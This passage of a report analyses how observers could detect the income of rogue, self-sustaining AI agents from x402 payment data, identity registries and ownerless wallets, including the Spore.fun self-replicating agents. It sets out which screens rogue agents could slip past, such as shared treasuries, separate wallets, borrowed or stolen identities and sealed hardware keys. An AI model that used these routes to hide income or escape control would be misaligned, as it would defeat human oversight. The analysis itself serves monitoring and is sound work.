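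Visa's number of payments is hard to reconcile with the three tiers. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base, over a period that ended two months later. Adding every payment they counted on Solana brings the total to 70 million. Unless payments on Polygon account for the difference, Artemis's filter must keep many payments that Ling and colleagues would call internal.

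Outsiders cannot check this, because Artemis keeps the details of its filter secret. Four Pillars explains that projects could otherwise try to evade the filter. It reports that the filter flagged an average of 64% of payments between November 2025 and February 2026. Secrecy is a sensible defence against people who manufacture payments, but it means that someone looking for rogue agents cannot tell whether the filter has removed those agents' payments.

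*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11.64 million settlements on Base, worth $639,049 in total, in the 30 days before 3 August 2026. It matches each payment to a token transfer and removes duplicates, but does not screen for manufactured activity. It finds 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers, and interprets this as an active market with many sellers.

Bitquery's data make that interpretation doubtful. Of the 80,642 addresses that received a payment on Base in July, fewer than 6% received one in August. Many of these addresses may have been experiments, or may have been created by existing sellers for individual sales. The wallet that paid three times a second was also active for roughly the last 19 days of the period Jin and colleagues studied. If their count includes that wallet, it made roughly 40% of the payments.

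At the high end, Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, an industry report written with Coinbase and two other companies in the business, gives $73 million and mentions no filter. Bitquery's total for August alone is $2.59 billion, but 88% of that went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains, and Bitquery says explicitly that these transfers have nothing to do with agents.

| Figure | Period | Payments | Value | What it counts |
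| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chainalysis, reported by Grigera Naón | Mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | 138 million | Not given | x402 payments on Base, no filter mentioned |
| Visa, with Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 payments, mostly on Base, Solana and Polygon, without identified fake trading and tests |
| Allium, reported by Levine | 30 days in early 2026 | Not given | About $3 million | x402 payments on the blockchain, including fake trading |
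| Artemis, reported by Levine | The same 30 days | Not given | $1.6 million | x402 payments without identified fake trading |
| Ling and colleagues | 280 days to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Signed USDC payments on Base through 30 facilitators, before sorting |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to 3 August 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million | USDC payments on Base through 21 facilitators, unscreened |
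| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Payments through known facilitators on Base, Solana and Polygon, before screening |
| Harvey | Since launch | 176 million | $73 million | x402 payments, no filter mentioned |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2,590 million | All USDC payments by signed authorisation on five blockchains |

Chainalysis's figure of 138 million is so close to Ling and colleagues' unsorted count in late June that it probably includes the November self-payments. Database labels can spread such errors. Dune, a widely used source of blockchain data, classifies every payment in its agent table as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence, and anyone who builds a chart from that table inherits the label.

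The number of payments and their value can also move in opposite directions. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that the monthly value of x402 payments had fallen 77% from its peak. Cryptopolitan (2026) reports 8.7 million transfers in the week of 17 August, the most of any week in 2026, worth only $367,950. Most payments are tiny, but payments of a dollar or more make up 95% of the value on Base, according to Crowdfund Insider's account of Chainalysis's research. A measure of whether rogue agents can cover their costs should count dollars rather than payments, since a million payments of a tenth of a cent total $1,000, which would keep one agent running for about six weeks at a dollar an hour.

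### What hides rogue income at present

Most of the x402 activity that could hide rogue income is manufactured or comes from plain automation. Even by Hodge's permissive test, only about $120,000 a month looks like agents buying things. So on x402, the concern that sanctioned agent commerce will hide rogue income is mostly about the future.

Manufactured activity is easier to filter out than genuine purchases by sanctioned agents because it often leaves evidence. For example, a wallet that pays itself is easy to spot. Genuine purchases leave no such evidence, so an observer would need outside information about who owns the wallet.

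Chainalysis sees signs that the forecast is coming true. Grigera Naón reports that in late 2025 the median new wallet made its first purchase 73 days after its first deposit. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined got another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, says growth is "likely to be exponential".

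Developers who give their agents working budgets would produce faster spending and repeated deposits, but so would operators who manufacture payments. Ling and colleagues describe one group in which the receiving wallet funded a payer and got its money back 16 seconds later. Payers like that spend almost immediately and get constant refills. Unless manufactured payments are filtered out, these patterns are weak evidence of demand.

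The internal tier may include some sanctioned commerce, if customers of companies that manage wallets account for part of it. Counting all $7.4 million of that tier would add about $800,000 a month. Sanctioned commerce would then be much larger than Hodge's figure suggests, but still smaller than the self-payments in the fictitious tier.

### Purchases by consumer agents

Sanctioned agents may be spending much more by card. If a personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots or Meta's Muse pays with its user's card, the totals above don't include the purchase. Visa distinguishes small payments between programs from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight or a subscription. It expects purchases for people to stay largely on cards, because the amounts are ordinary and the existing card system handles them well.

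Surveys give a rough idea of how much shoppers use AI. In Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026), 48% of online shoppers had used AI to research their most recent purchase, and three in ten had used ChatGPT or another OpenAI tool. Using AI for research is very different from letting it pay, and the same survey found that people were more guarded about payment. Only 23% of merchants could tell AI-driven traffic from human traffic, so most could not say how much they sell to agents.

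Newer payment systems will make blockchain data less complete. The Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo launched in March 2026, lets software pay by stablecoin or by other means. Visa added support for card payments over the protocol that same month, according to Forrester's *Agentic Payments In B2C Commerce*. Dune's table includes only the payments that settle on Tempo's blockchain. The protocol settled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks, by Visa's count.

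This gap helps anyone watching blockchain income, because card purchases by millions of personal agents never enter the total and so can't hide a rogue agent's stablecoin income. That would change if those purchases moved to stablecoins. A single large retailer making the switch could be enough, since the whole x402 market on Base was worth only $639,049 in the month that Jin and colleagues measured.

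### Screens built to find customers can discard rogue agents

Analysts designed these screens to find out how many real customers x402 has. A rogue population may not look like real customers at all.

Suppose 200 rogue agents share a treasury. Each agent receives $50 from it in a separate wallet, buys model access from the same supplier at a cent per request, and sends its earnings back. These wallets would look a lot like the lnpay group, with identical deposits from one funder and tiny payments to one recipient.

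Ling and colleagues' main rule should put the purchases in the unattributed tier, because a payment to an independent supplier leaves the group. But their method starts from a busy recipient and traces who funded its payers. When a real service has both ordinary customers and a fleet with one dedicated funder, the method puts the fleet's payments in the internal tier. The 200 agents' purchases could therefore be classified as internal even if the supplier has no connection to the agents.

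Other screens would catch other rogue behaviour.

| Screen | What it is meant to remove | Rogue activity it could remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payer and recipient share a dedicated funder | An operator's payments to itself | Agents with one treasury that buy from one supplier or from each other |
| Seller has fewer than ten buyers | Test sites and thin traffic | An agent that earns its living from a few regular clients |
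| One or two payers supply most of a flow | Bulk transfers | An agent with one large client |
| Payer always pays the same price | Scripts | An agent that buys only model access at a fixed price |
| Seller is missing from the catalogue | Payments with no identifiable service | An agent that finds its clients privately |

Timing could also mislead an observer. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where zero means the same rate at every hour. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the catalogue, 0.12 for payers in the internal groups and 0.08 for fictitious payers. Ling and colleagues think the daily rhythm comes from human demand. An agent without an owner can buy at any hour, so its activity would be nearly flat and look manufactured unless its clients' requests determined when it bought.

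A rogue agent that kept its own wallet, sold to dozens of clients and bought from several suppliers would pass nearly all of these screens. Rogue agents might well prefer separate wallets, since with a shared treasury one frozen or stolen balance can stop them all. But nobody knows how they would organise their money, and a screen that works only if they avoid the simplest arrangement, a shared treasury, is a poor basis for a warning measure.

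Removing the fictitious tier takes out 54% of the value on Base and almost no rogue income, because a wallet gains nothing by paying itself, and a closed group neither receives payments from outsiders nor buys anything from them, at least in USDC. An observer should discard these payments but keep watching the wallets, since a wallet that pays itself may earn real money later.

An observer can add up what each group in the internal tier receives from outside, instead of deleting the group. The sum has to include ordinary transfers as well as x402 payments. A rogue population that rents its computers has to bring in enough outside money to pay for them, however much its agents pay one another. The lnpay wallets took in $1,261,430 through x402, but only $314 of it came from outside the group, which would keep one agent running for about 13 days at a dollar an hour.

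## Subtract the payments that have a known owner

Even after discarding manufactured activity, an observer still has to separate rogue agents from honest ones. One way is to remove all income that leads to an accountable person or company and watch what is left:

$$U = T - I$$

Let $T$ be the total income of AI agents, $I$ the part with an identified owner, and $U$ the remainder. A rogue agent has no owner, so its income should be in $U$.

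The owner who matters here is the receiving wallet's owner. Suppose an identified shopper's agent pays an unknown wallet one cent for a data lookup. The buyer is traceable, but the cent is income for the unknown seller, which may be a rogue agent. Subtracting every payment with an identified buyer would therefore remove any rogue income that came from those buyers. Most identity schemes for AI agents identify buyers, because their main purpose is to protect merchants from fraudulent orders.

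### Signed permissions and registered agents

Google released the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two signed permissions called mandates, one for the goods and one for the money. A user who is present approves the exact purchase and signs both. A user who will be away signs a set of limits in advance, such as buying a pair of shoes once they cost less than $100. These limits include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. When the agent finds the shoes, it signs the specific purchase and presents it along with the user's signed limits.

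The merchant checks the mandate for the goods. The company that supplies the card or other payment credential, the card network and the merchant's payment processor check the mandate for the money. They share receipts with each other and with the agent, and the agent shows each checker only the limits it needs. These records are not public. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample in which an agent pays over x402, so some stablecoin payments may have a signed mandate that someone watching the blockchain would normally not see.

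AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's. Anyone checking the payment then has to take the company's word that a user agreed to it. The specification does not cover what happens when an agent passes its mandate to another agent, so the trail may end there.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay identify the agent itself. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Cloudflare checks these agents for merchants. A developer registers an agent with Visa or Mastercard, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website and marks each one as browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the key, then checks the signature, the time limits and a one-off number that stops anyone from reusing an old request.

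A valid signature proves that the request came from someone or something holding a registered key, but the evidence about the owner comes from registration. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard verifies agents before they can transact and issues them payment tokens that make each transaction traceable. Visa ties each purchase in its European programme to a verified user. It has also announced a directory of agents and merchants it has verified (Visa, 2026). The merchant entries are more useful for subtracting income because merchants receive it.

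In June 2026, Mastercard (2026) extended its scheme to small payments between programs by card, bank account or stablecoin, and promised every agent a credential. Weiss (2026), in *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments*, reports that Mastercard uses public blockchains, including Base, Solana and Polygon, to record the permissions people give their agents, so that several parties can check them. According to Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, however, an agent pays with vouchers that stay off the blockchain, and sellers later combine them into one settlement, in stablecoins or ordinary currency. An outsider might therefore see that an agent is allowed to spend $500, but not how much it spent or who earned the money.

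### Wallet checks and the public registry

Whether a wallet company knows its customers depends largely on who holds the wallet's key. A regulated company that holds keys for its customers has to check who they are. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a law firm's notes on an industry discussion, compares these checks to a bank's.

Wallets made for AI agents often require much less. Coinbase's *FAQ* describes an agent wallet that the user controls through a code sent by email. Coinbase does not hold the funds, and it lets developers build with such wallets without verifying their business. Circle also uses an emailed code, and notes that an agent with access to the inbox can log in and carry out every wallet operation. An agent with its own email account could presumably do the same without any person involved.

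The Paypers' *Coinbase launches Agentic Wallets for autonomous AI agents* reports that Coinbase screens its agent wallets' transactions. This screening can stop payments to known criminals, but it does not identify the wallet's owner.

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. According to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, each entry is a token that anyone can look up and its holder can transfer, and the standard does not cover payments. An entry can name a wallet for the agent, and CryptoSlate explains that changing this wallet requires a cryptographic signature. This prevents a stranger from redirecting the agent's income, but the rightful holder may still be anonymous. Proof that the agent controls its listed web address is optional.

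Hodge points out that people declare ownership in such registries voluntarily, that nobody verifies the declarations and that most participants don't make one.

| Scheme | What the check establishes | Who checks | Who can see the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | A user, or the agent's provider, signed a permission covering the purchase | Merchant, credential supplier, card network and payment processor | The companies involved and the agent |
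| Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay | The request came from a registered agent's key | Visa or Mastercard at registration, then the merchant or Cloudflare | The merchant, Cloudflare and the card network |
| Agent Pay for Machines | The agent has a credential and permission to spend | Mastercard and participating companies | Anyone can see the recorded permission, but not individual payments |
| Wallet whose key a regulated company holds | The customer's legal identity | The company | The company, and authorities that can demand its records |
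| Agent wallet with an email login | Someone or something can read the inbox | The wallet provider | The wallet provider |
| ERC-8004 | The holder of a key made or changed the entry | The registry's program on the blockchain | Everyone |

The strongest evidence of ownership is private, and the public registry has almost no evidence about people. An outside observer therefore needs help from card networks and wallet companies to subtract much income.

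### What the registry contains

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 ERC-8004 identities on 26 blockchain networks on 3 August 2026. Most show little sign of use. BNB Smart Chain has 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback records, which rate an agent's work. Base has 10% of the identities and 79% of the feedback.

Jin and colleagues sampled 746 registered identities on Celo, Base and BNB Smart Chain to find out what agents do with their wallets. All of these identities advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call outside tools. For each identity, the researchers looked up the agent wallet in the registry, or used the address that held the entry if no wallet was listed. Some identities shared a wallet, so the sample came to 605 wallets.

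Of these, 445 (74%) had sent at least one successful transaction between 1 January and 1 August. The share was 91% on BNB Smart Chain, 85% on Base and 40% on Celo. Celo has the most identities of this type, so weighting each network by its number of them lowers the overall share to about 63%. This figure does not represent the whole registry, because only about 5% of registered identities advertise a service this way, and they are probably more active than the rest.

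The test also measures whether a wallet sends transactions, not whether it earns income, so a wallet that only receives money counts as inactive. A wallet that buys only over x402 also counts as inactive, because the facilitator appears as the sender. Some of the 160 inactive wallets could therefore be earning or spending every day. Many of the active ones may just be trading, since token swaps made up 31% of the transactions that Jin and colleagues could classify.

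The registry is also too small to cover the market. It had 40,591 identities on Base, where 84,314 addresses had received an x402 payment in the previous 30 days. Even if each identity belonged to a different seller, more than half of the sellers would be missing. For the sellers it covers, the registry shows which address holds the entry, but not which person or company is accountable for it.

### Why a small remainder is unreliable

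Suppose an observer estimates total agent income at 100, give or take 5, and identified income at 97, give or take 3. The remainder is 3. If the two errors are independent, the error in the remainder is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2} \approx 5.8$$

The remainder is therefore 3, give or take about 6, which gives an ordinary range of about −3 to 9. The total was uncertain by 5%, but the remainder is uncertain by nearly 200%, because the subtraction removed 97% of the income and none of the error. Income can't be negative, so a result below zero only means that the observer has overestimated identified income, underestimated the total, or both. The remainder would have to be about 12, four times its estimated size, to be two typical errors above zero.

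Changes over time are even harder to detect. If each month's errors are independent, the difference between two months has an error of about 8, so an increase from 3 to 9 could easily be chance. An error that stayed the same every month would cancel out, but the error changes whenever a wallet company improves its records or a card network adds a new type of payment.

The 5% error in the total comes from deciding which settlements are agents' income, since a blockchain records every settlement exactly. Published totals for x402 alone differ by far more than 5%.

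Adding up the identified payments can count some of them more than once. The credential supplier, the card network and the payment processor may all check the same AP2 mandate for a single card purchase. If each reported its volume and the observer added the reports together, the purchase would count three times. The remainder would look too small and might even be negative.

Subtracting wallet by wallet avoids much of this. An observer with a list of owned wallets can remove them and add up what the others received, without estimating the two large totals. If 5% of the remaining income turns out not to belong to agents, the result changes from 3 to 2.85. Mistakes in the list still matter, but double counting isn't a problem because removing a wallet twice has no further effect. A list of wallets is therefore much more useful than a sales total, though companies may be reluctant to share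 one. They could instead confirm whether a particular wallet has a verified owner, without saying who it is.

### How statisticians estimate hidden income

Economists have used subtraction for decades to estimate income that people hide from the tax authorities. One method compares a country's total spending with the total income people report. The two should match, so if spending is higher, the difference may be undeclared income. But the difference also includes any other errors in either measure.

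Another method is to look for unexplained cash, since people who hide income often prefer to be paid in it. In 1977 the American economist Peter Gutmann assumed that there had been almost no hidden economy between 1937 and 1941, and treated the ratio of cash to checking deposits in those years as normal. By 1976 the ratio was much higher. He attributed the extra cash to hidden activity, which he estimated at about $176 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the US economy.

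Critics pointed out that the ratio rose largely because checking deposits grew slowly. Two Federal Reserve economists, Richard Porter and Ruth Judson, estimated in 1996 that 55% to 70% of US currency was abroad. Gutmann had counted whatever he could not otherwise explain as hidden activity.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. A student's unregistered weather service and a rogue agent both end up in the remainder, and so does a large company's new wallet until someone labels it. People who quote a figure for "unidentified agent income" can easily end up calling it "rogue agent income".

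Tax authorities have a more direct method. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much income people fail to report. Auditors miss some hidden income too, so the agency adjusts its estimates upwards. But an auditor can find out why a particular return is wrong, which subtraction can't show.

An observer of AI agents could do something similar by drawing a random sample of payments from the remainder and trying to trace the owners. Suppose the remainder is $500,000 a month, and the observer draws 200 payments so that a $10 payment is ten times as likely to be drawn as a $1 payment. If the observer traces the receiving wallets of 150 payments to a person or company, a quarter of the remainder is still unexplained, which is $125,000, give or take about $15,000 from sampling. This is roughly an upper limit on the rogue income in the remainder, because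 some honest owners will be impossible to trace. The limit doesn't hold if a rogue agent can invent a convincing owner.

### Whether honest agents will leave the remainder

In the optimistic case, sanctioned agent commerce moves to identified channels as it grows, so honest agents drop out of the remainder and rogue income becomes easier to see. Some participants in the discussion that Clifford Chance summarised expected merchants to decide which agents may buy from them. They also thought that agents would need a certificate to be widely accepted, and that uncertified agents would operate at the margins. Mastercard lists more than 30 companies that support its scheme for small payments, including Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe, so identified channels may spread to stablecoins as well as cards.

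As more owners registered, subtraction would improve over time, unlike a filter with constant rates, because the leak rate (the share of legitimate income without an identified owner) would fall. But the leak rate has to fall as fast as the market grows just to keep the amount of legitimate income left after subtraction from growing.

Suppose legitimate income is $5 million a month and 10% of it has no identified owner. Subtracting the payments with known owners leaves $500,000 of legitimate income. If legitimate income grows to $50 million a month and the unidentified share falls to 3%, that remainder triples to $1.5 million, even though identification has improved. The unidentified share would have to fall to 1% for the remainder to stay at $500,000.

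Subtraction is still worthwhile in this example. If totals fluctuate by 20%, rogue income of $300,000 could go unnoticed in the $1.5 million remainder, compared with $10 million in the unfiltered total. Subtraction only helps this much if the identified share is accurate. An error of one percentage point in that share changes the remainder by $500,000, more than the $300,000 fluctuation.

Many honest sellers also have little reason to register. A developer who sells data lookups for a cent each gains nothing from a certificate if buyers don't ask for one. Roundtable participants mentioned the internet's culture of privacy as an obstacle and warned that competing identity schemes could fragment the market. For example, an agent registered with Visa may look ownerless to someone who can check only ERC-8004.

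The timing is uncertain too. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, told Weiss that he did not expect its payment scheme for machines to bring in huge revenue within a year, but did expect a meaningful market over five years. A market that develops that slowly may come too late to expose a rogue population that appears in the next year or two.

The optimistic view is more convincing for purchases from large merchants, who can refuse unregistered agents, than for small sales of data and software between programs. A rogue agent would be most likely to earn an honest income from those small sales. For now, many legitimate payments of that kind will probably still have no known owner.

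### Borrowed and purchased identities

A rogue agent can also keep its payments out of the remainder by using someone else's identity. ERC-8004 entries are transferable, so a rogue agent could buy one that already has good feedback. An agent that steals a registered key can sign requests as the original agent until someone revokes the key. People already lend criminals their bank accounts for a fee, and some would presumably open a wallet for an AI agent on the same terms. A rogue agent would need a wallet with a verified owner to receive income, but a buyer's stolen identity would let it spend without drawing attention.

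Borrowed identities lower the capture rate, so the remainder can fall even while rogue income rises. The agents best able to borrow an identity may also earn the most, so the largest earners could disappear from the remainder first.

Blocking known wallets would not solve this. According to the Clifford Chance notes, software can create millions of wallets in seconds and an individual agent may exist only briefly, so an identity check can soon be out of date.

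An observer can limit the damage by rechecking identifications over time. Transfers of ERC-8004 entries are visible on the blockchain, so the observer can put a transferred entry's wallet back into the remainder until the new holder proves who they are. A wallet company can repeat its checks when a customer's wallet suddenly starts buying computing power around the clock. Borrowed identities also leave evidence outside the payment data. The owner of a stolen card usually disputes the charges, and an investigator can question a person who lent their name. The observer would have to collect this evidence separately, because the subtraction has already removed the income it concerns.

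## Measure the income of wallets that no person owns

A payment with no known owner usually still belongs to someone, so an observer looking for rogue income among such payments needs evidence that nobody owns the wallet that receives them. An *ownerless wallet* is one whose funds no person can move and whose surplus no person collects. People and companies normally want to keep control of their money, so ordinary commerce is a less likely explanation for growth in these wallets' income than for growth in the total. But a public blockchain records payments, not ownership, so the observer has to infer who owns a wallet or that nobody does.

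### Three powers of an owner

An owner can normally stop an AI agent, move its funds and collect its surplus. But different people can hold these powers, and some may belong to no one.

The person who set up the agent may have kept a copy of the wallet's secret key, and the company whose computer the agent runs on might be able to take one. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an agent whose secret key determines the weights of its neural network, but acknowledges that an operator can still halt or seize an agent that runs on a single machine. It makes more sense to count as owners only people who have the key or can recover it by normal means, such as a backup, because if everyone who could break in counted, almost no wallet on a rented server would be ownerless.

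The surplus is what remains after the agent has paid its costs. A supplier who sells the agent computing power doesn't collect any of the surplus, but someone who receives half of the agent's profit every month does, even without the wallet's key.

The people who profit from an agent may not be able to stop it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running.

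Whether a wallet is ownerless depends on who can move its funds and who collects the surplus. This is a separate question from whether an agent is rogue, which depends mainly on who can stop it.

| Case | Who can move the funds | Who collects the surplus | Who can stop the agent | Is the wallet ownerless? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trading bot that its developer has abandoned | The developer, who still has the key | Nobody at present | The developer or the hosting company | No |
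| Agent whose key is sealed in secure hardware | Only the program | Nobody, unless the program pays someone | Whoever runs the machine | Yes, if the program pays no one a surplus |
| Agent whose owner died without passing on the key | Only the program | Nobody, even if it still pays into the owner's old wallet | The hosting company, if there is only one | Yes |
| Copy that pays a share to its developer | Only the copy | The developer, in part | Possibly nobody | No |

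Measuring the income of ownerless wallets can raise false alarms and miss rogue agents. The measure would include the sealed-key agent, which has an ownerless wallet but isn't rogue, since someone can unplug it, and would leave out the copy that pays its developer, which may well be rogue but has a wallet with an owner.

Some rogue agents have no wallet to measure. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* describes the agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as rogue but not self-sustaining, because they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power.

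### When an owner dies or loses the key

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes three ways an agent can outlive its owner's control. The owner can die, lose the key, or be an online organisation whose members stop taking part. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard from 2035, so it is not evidence that many such agents exist. But it identifies a real measurement problem. When the owner loses control, "nothing on the chain marks the transition", and the agent goes on trading and paying its bills as before.

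The abandoned trading bot could become ownerless in the same way. Its developer can empty the wallet at any time, but nobody could if the developer lost their only copy of the key. The payments would look the same in either case.

A dead owner can appear to be alive, because an agent that sends its profit to the owner's personal wallet every month will keep doing so after the owner dies. The observer should therefore check whether anyone spends the money. Hu and Fangting also mention an Ethereum proposal, ERC-7878, that lets people record a will for their tokens and announce a death on the blockchain. If agents' owners used it, observers could see some of these changes.

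### How copies share money with their developer

Qu and colleagues describe three ways for an agent that copies itself to organise its money:

- With independent wallets, each copy controls its own wallet and keeps everything it earns. These wallets are ownerless.
- With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw from one wallet that the developer set up. The developer can withdraw the money, so the wallet has an owner.
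- With dual wallets, each copy has a private wallet for its own costs and a second wallet that it shares with the developer. When the private balance passes a threshold, the copy moves part of its surplus to the shared wallet, which Qu and colleagues compare to a tax.

Dual wallets are the hardest to classify. The agent in the earlier example earns $200 a week and keeps $20 after costs. If it starts with nothing and begins sharing its surplus once its private balance reaches $500, its private wallet will look ownerless for 25 weeks, until the first transfer.

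Early self-funding agents will probably share money with their developers, so they may not have ownerless wallets. But Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents with independent wallets as experiments, without trying to profit from them.

### What a sealed key proves

Some developers deliberately give up access to an agent's wallet. They run the agent in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that stops even the machine's administrator from reading or changing the program inside. The hardware can issue a signed certificate with a fingerprint of the running code. Outsiders can check that fingerprint against the published code.

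Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent called TEE_HEE that had its own Twitter account and Ethereum wallet. The program generated the wallet's key inside protected hardware and never sent it out. Securing the Twitter account took more work because people can recover a lost password. The developers handed over the account and an email address without recovery options, and the program changed both passwords. It also removed linked phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.

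The developers still had some control. Seven days after launch, the program would reveal the account's credentials to them, and they could stop the agent at any time by unplugging its machine. Allen and colleagues distinguish between keeping a computation secret, protecting it from tampering and keeping it available. Secure hardware helps with the first two, but it can't keep a computation running when the machine loses power.

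A certificate is better evidence that no person owns a wallet than anything in the wallet's payment history, provided that someone reads the code. This check is needed because the program might send its profit to the developer or obey a withdrawal command, even if the key never leaves the hardware. Certificates are also optional, and a rogue agent that wants to avoid attention has little reason to publish one.

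### What happened at Spore.fun

Spore.fun is the best-documented attempt to create a population of agents that support themselves financially. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure hardware, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it for four months through social media posts, blockchain records and interviews with its core developers.

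Each agent creates a joke cryptocurrency, promotes it on X and uses the proceeds to pay for computing power. If the total value of its tokens reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring with small random changes, for example in how often they post. If it doesn't reach the threshold by a deadline, such as 14 days, it is supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

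The original agent had 13 recorded descendants over four generations, with two in the first, six in the second, four in the third and one in the fourth. On 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072.45 in its wallet. The descendants stopped running partly because automated traders bought up new tokens the moment they went on sale, which left little for other buyers. The developers had to rewrite the launch procedure to protect later generations.

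The agents' keys are in secure hardware, so in theory no person can move their funds. People still influence the agents, though. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), holders of a parent's tokens vote on the traits of its offspring. Under the rules for one branch of the family, offspring also set aside a share of their profit for their parents. Since the parents are agents too, an observer should count those payments as transfers within the population, not payouts to an owner.

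Accounts conflict on whether anyone can stop the agents. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) and in their paper on governing decentralised AI that even the original developers cannot terminate them. But their 2025 case study describes a kill switch that lets the developers terminate any agent at will. The case study is better evidence because it draws on interviews with the developers. The developers may have removed the switch since then, but a brief description in a more theoretical paper is weak evidence that they did. Phala also describes the agents as running on its own servers, which would give it another way to stop them.

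Spore.fun also shows why wealth should not be confused with income. At a dollar an hour, the original agent's $114,072 would keep it running for about 13 years even if it earned nothing. Its tokens had a total market value of $1.1 million, but that figure is the latest price times the total number of tokens, including those that other people hold.

### How to calculate ownerless income

An observer could measure ownerless income in six steps:

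1. Choose candidate wallets by a fixed rule that ignores how much they earn. Candidates could include wallets that regularly buy model access, wallets in agent registries and agents that companies advertise as independent. For example, EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* lists Sovra, a cartoonist agent that "earns for its survival".
2. Group wallets that seem to have the same operator, using signs such as a dedicated funder.
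3. Follow the money that leaves each group, and exclude groups that pay a surplus to an identified person or company.
4. Separate income from outsiders from top-ups, transfers within the group and price gains.
5. Sort the remaining groups by how strong the evidence is that they are ownerless, and report each category separately.
6. Every month, calculate the total and median income, the number of groups that cover their costs, and how many continue to do so.

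Step 4 can change the result a lot. Suppose a wallet receives $1,000 in a month. Of that, $400 is a top-up from a funder, $250 comes from another wallet in its group, and $200 comes from selling tokens it had bought for $150. Only the remaining $150 comes from customers.

The token sale also made a profit of $50. Trading profits matter because an agent can fund itself with them, but the observer should report them separately, since a rising market increases them in many wallets at once. Gains on tokens that the agent hasn't sold shouldn't count. Money from selling a token that the agent created, as at Spore.fun, comes from outsiders, but the observer should also report it separately because it depends on speculation. Stolen funds count too, since they can pay for computing power just as earnings can.

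The wallets' total income can fall even as more of them earn enough to run an agent. Suppose one of 100 candidate wallets earns $50,000 a month and the others earn $20 each, for a total of $51,980. The next month, the large wallet's income halves to $25,000, but 30 of the small ones start earning $800. The total falls by 3%, to $50,380, but the number of wallets that earn enough to run an agent at a dollar an hour, or about $730 a month, rises from one to 31.

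The median wouldn't show this change either, because 69 of the wallets still earn $20. It is still useful because it shows whether a typical candidate can support itself, and one very successful wallet can't distort it.

Survival rates help separate lasting income from short bursts. For example, the observer could report how many of the groups that first covered their costs in January still did in April. When a wallet goes quiet, the observer should check whether its money has moved to a new address and, if so, follow it. If there is no new address, it is safer to call the agent dormant than dead, because, as Hu and Fangting point out, anyone can revive a bankrupt agent by topping up its wallet.

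### Evidence for and against an owner

Marino and Juels point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2026) that owners are easier to find where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or where a company holds the keys, because regulators often require identity checks there. But some exchanges barely enforce these checks, and services like Tornado Cash can make the money hard to trace before it arrives.

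| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wallet regularly sends its surplus to an exchange account | A person owns it, and the exchange may know who | The agent may be paying a supplier, or the owner may have died |
| The surplus returns to the wallet that first funded the agent | The funder owns it | The funder may be another agent |
| Someone tops up the wallet whenever it runs low | It has a sponsor | Another agent may be sending the money |
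| A certificate shows a sealed key, and the code pays no one a surplus | It is ownerless | The reader may have missed a way to withdraw money |
| The owner has died or reported a lost key | It is ownerless | An heir or a thief may have a copy |
| The agent spends its surplus on more copies | It may be ownerless | A company may be expanding its business |
| Nobody has received a payout for a long time | It may be ownerless | The owner may be saving, or may have forgotten about it |

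The absence of payouts is the easiest of these signs to look for, but it proves little over a short period. Suppose that 1% of candidate wallets are ownerless and that a human owner has a one-in-six chance of withdrawing money in any given month. Among the wallets that have made no payout after $n$ months, the ownerless share is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times (5/6)^n}$$

After three months, that share is only about 2%, because 58% of human owners haven't withdrawn anything yet. It rises to 8% after a year and 45% after two years. But a rogue population that doubled every three months would grow 256-fold in two years, so waiting for better evidence defeats the purpose of a warning measure.

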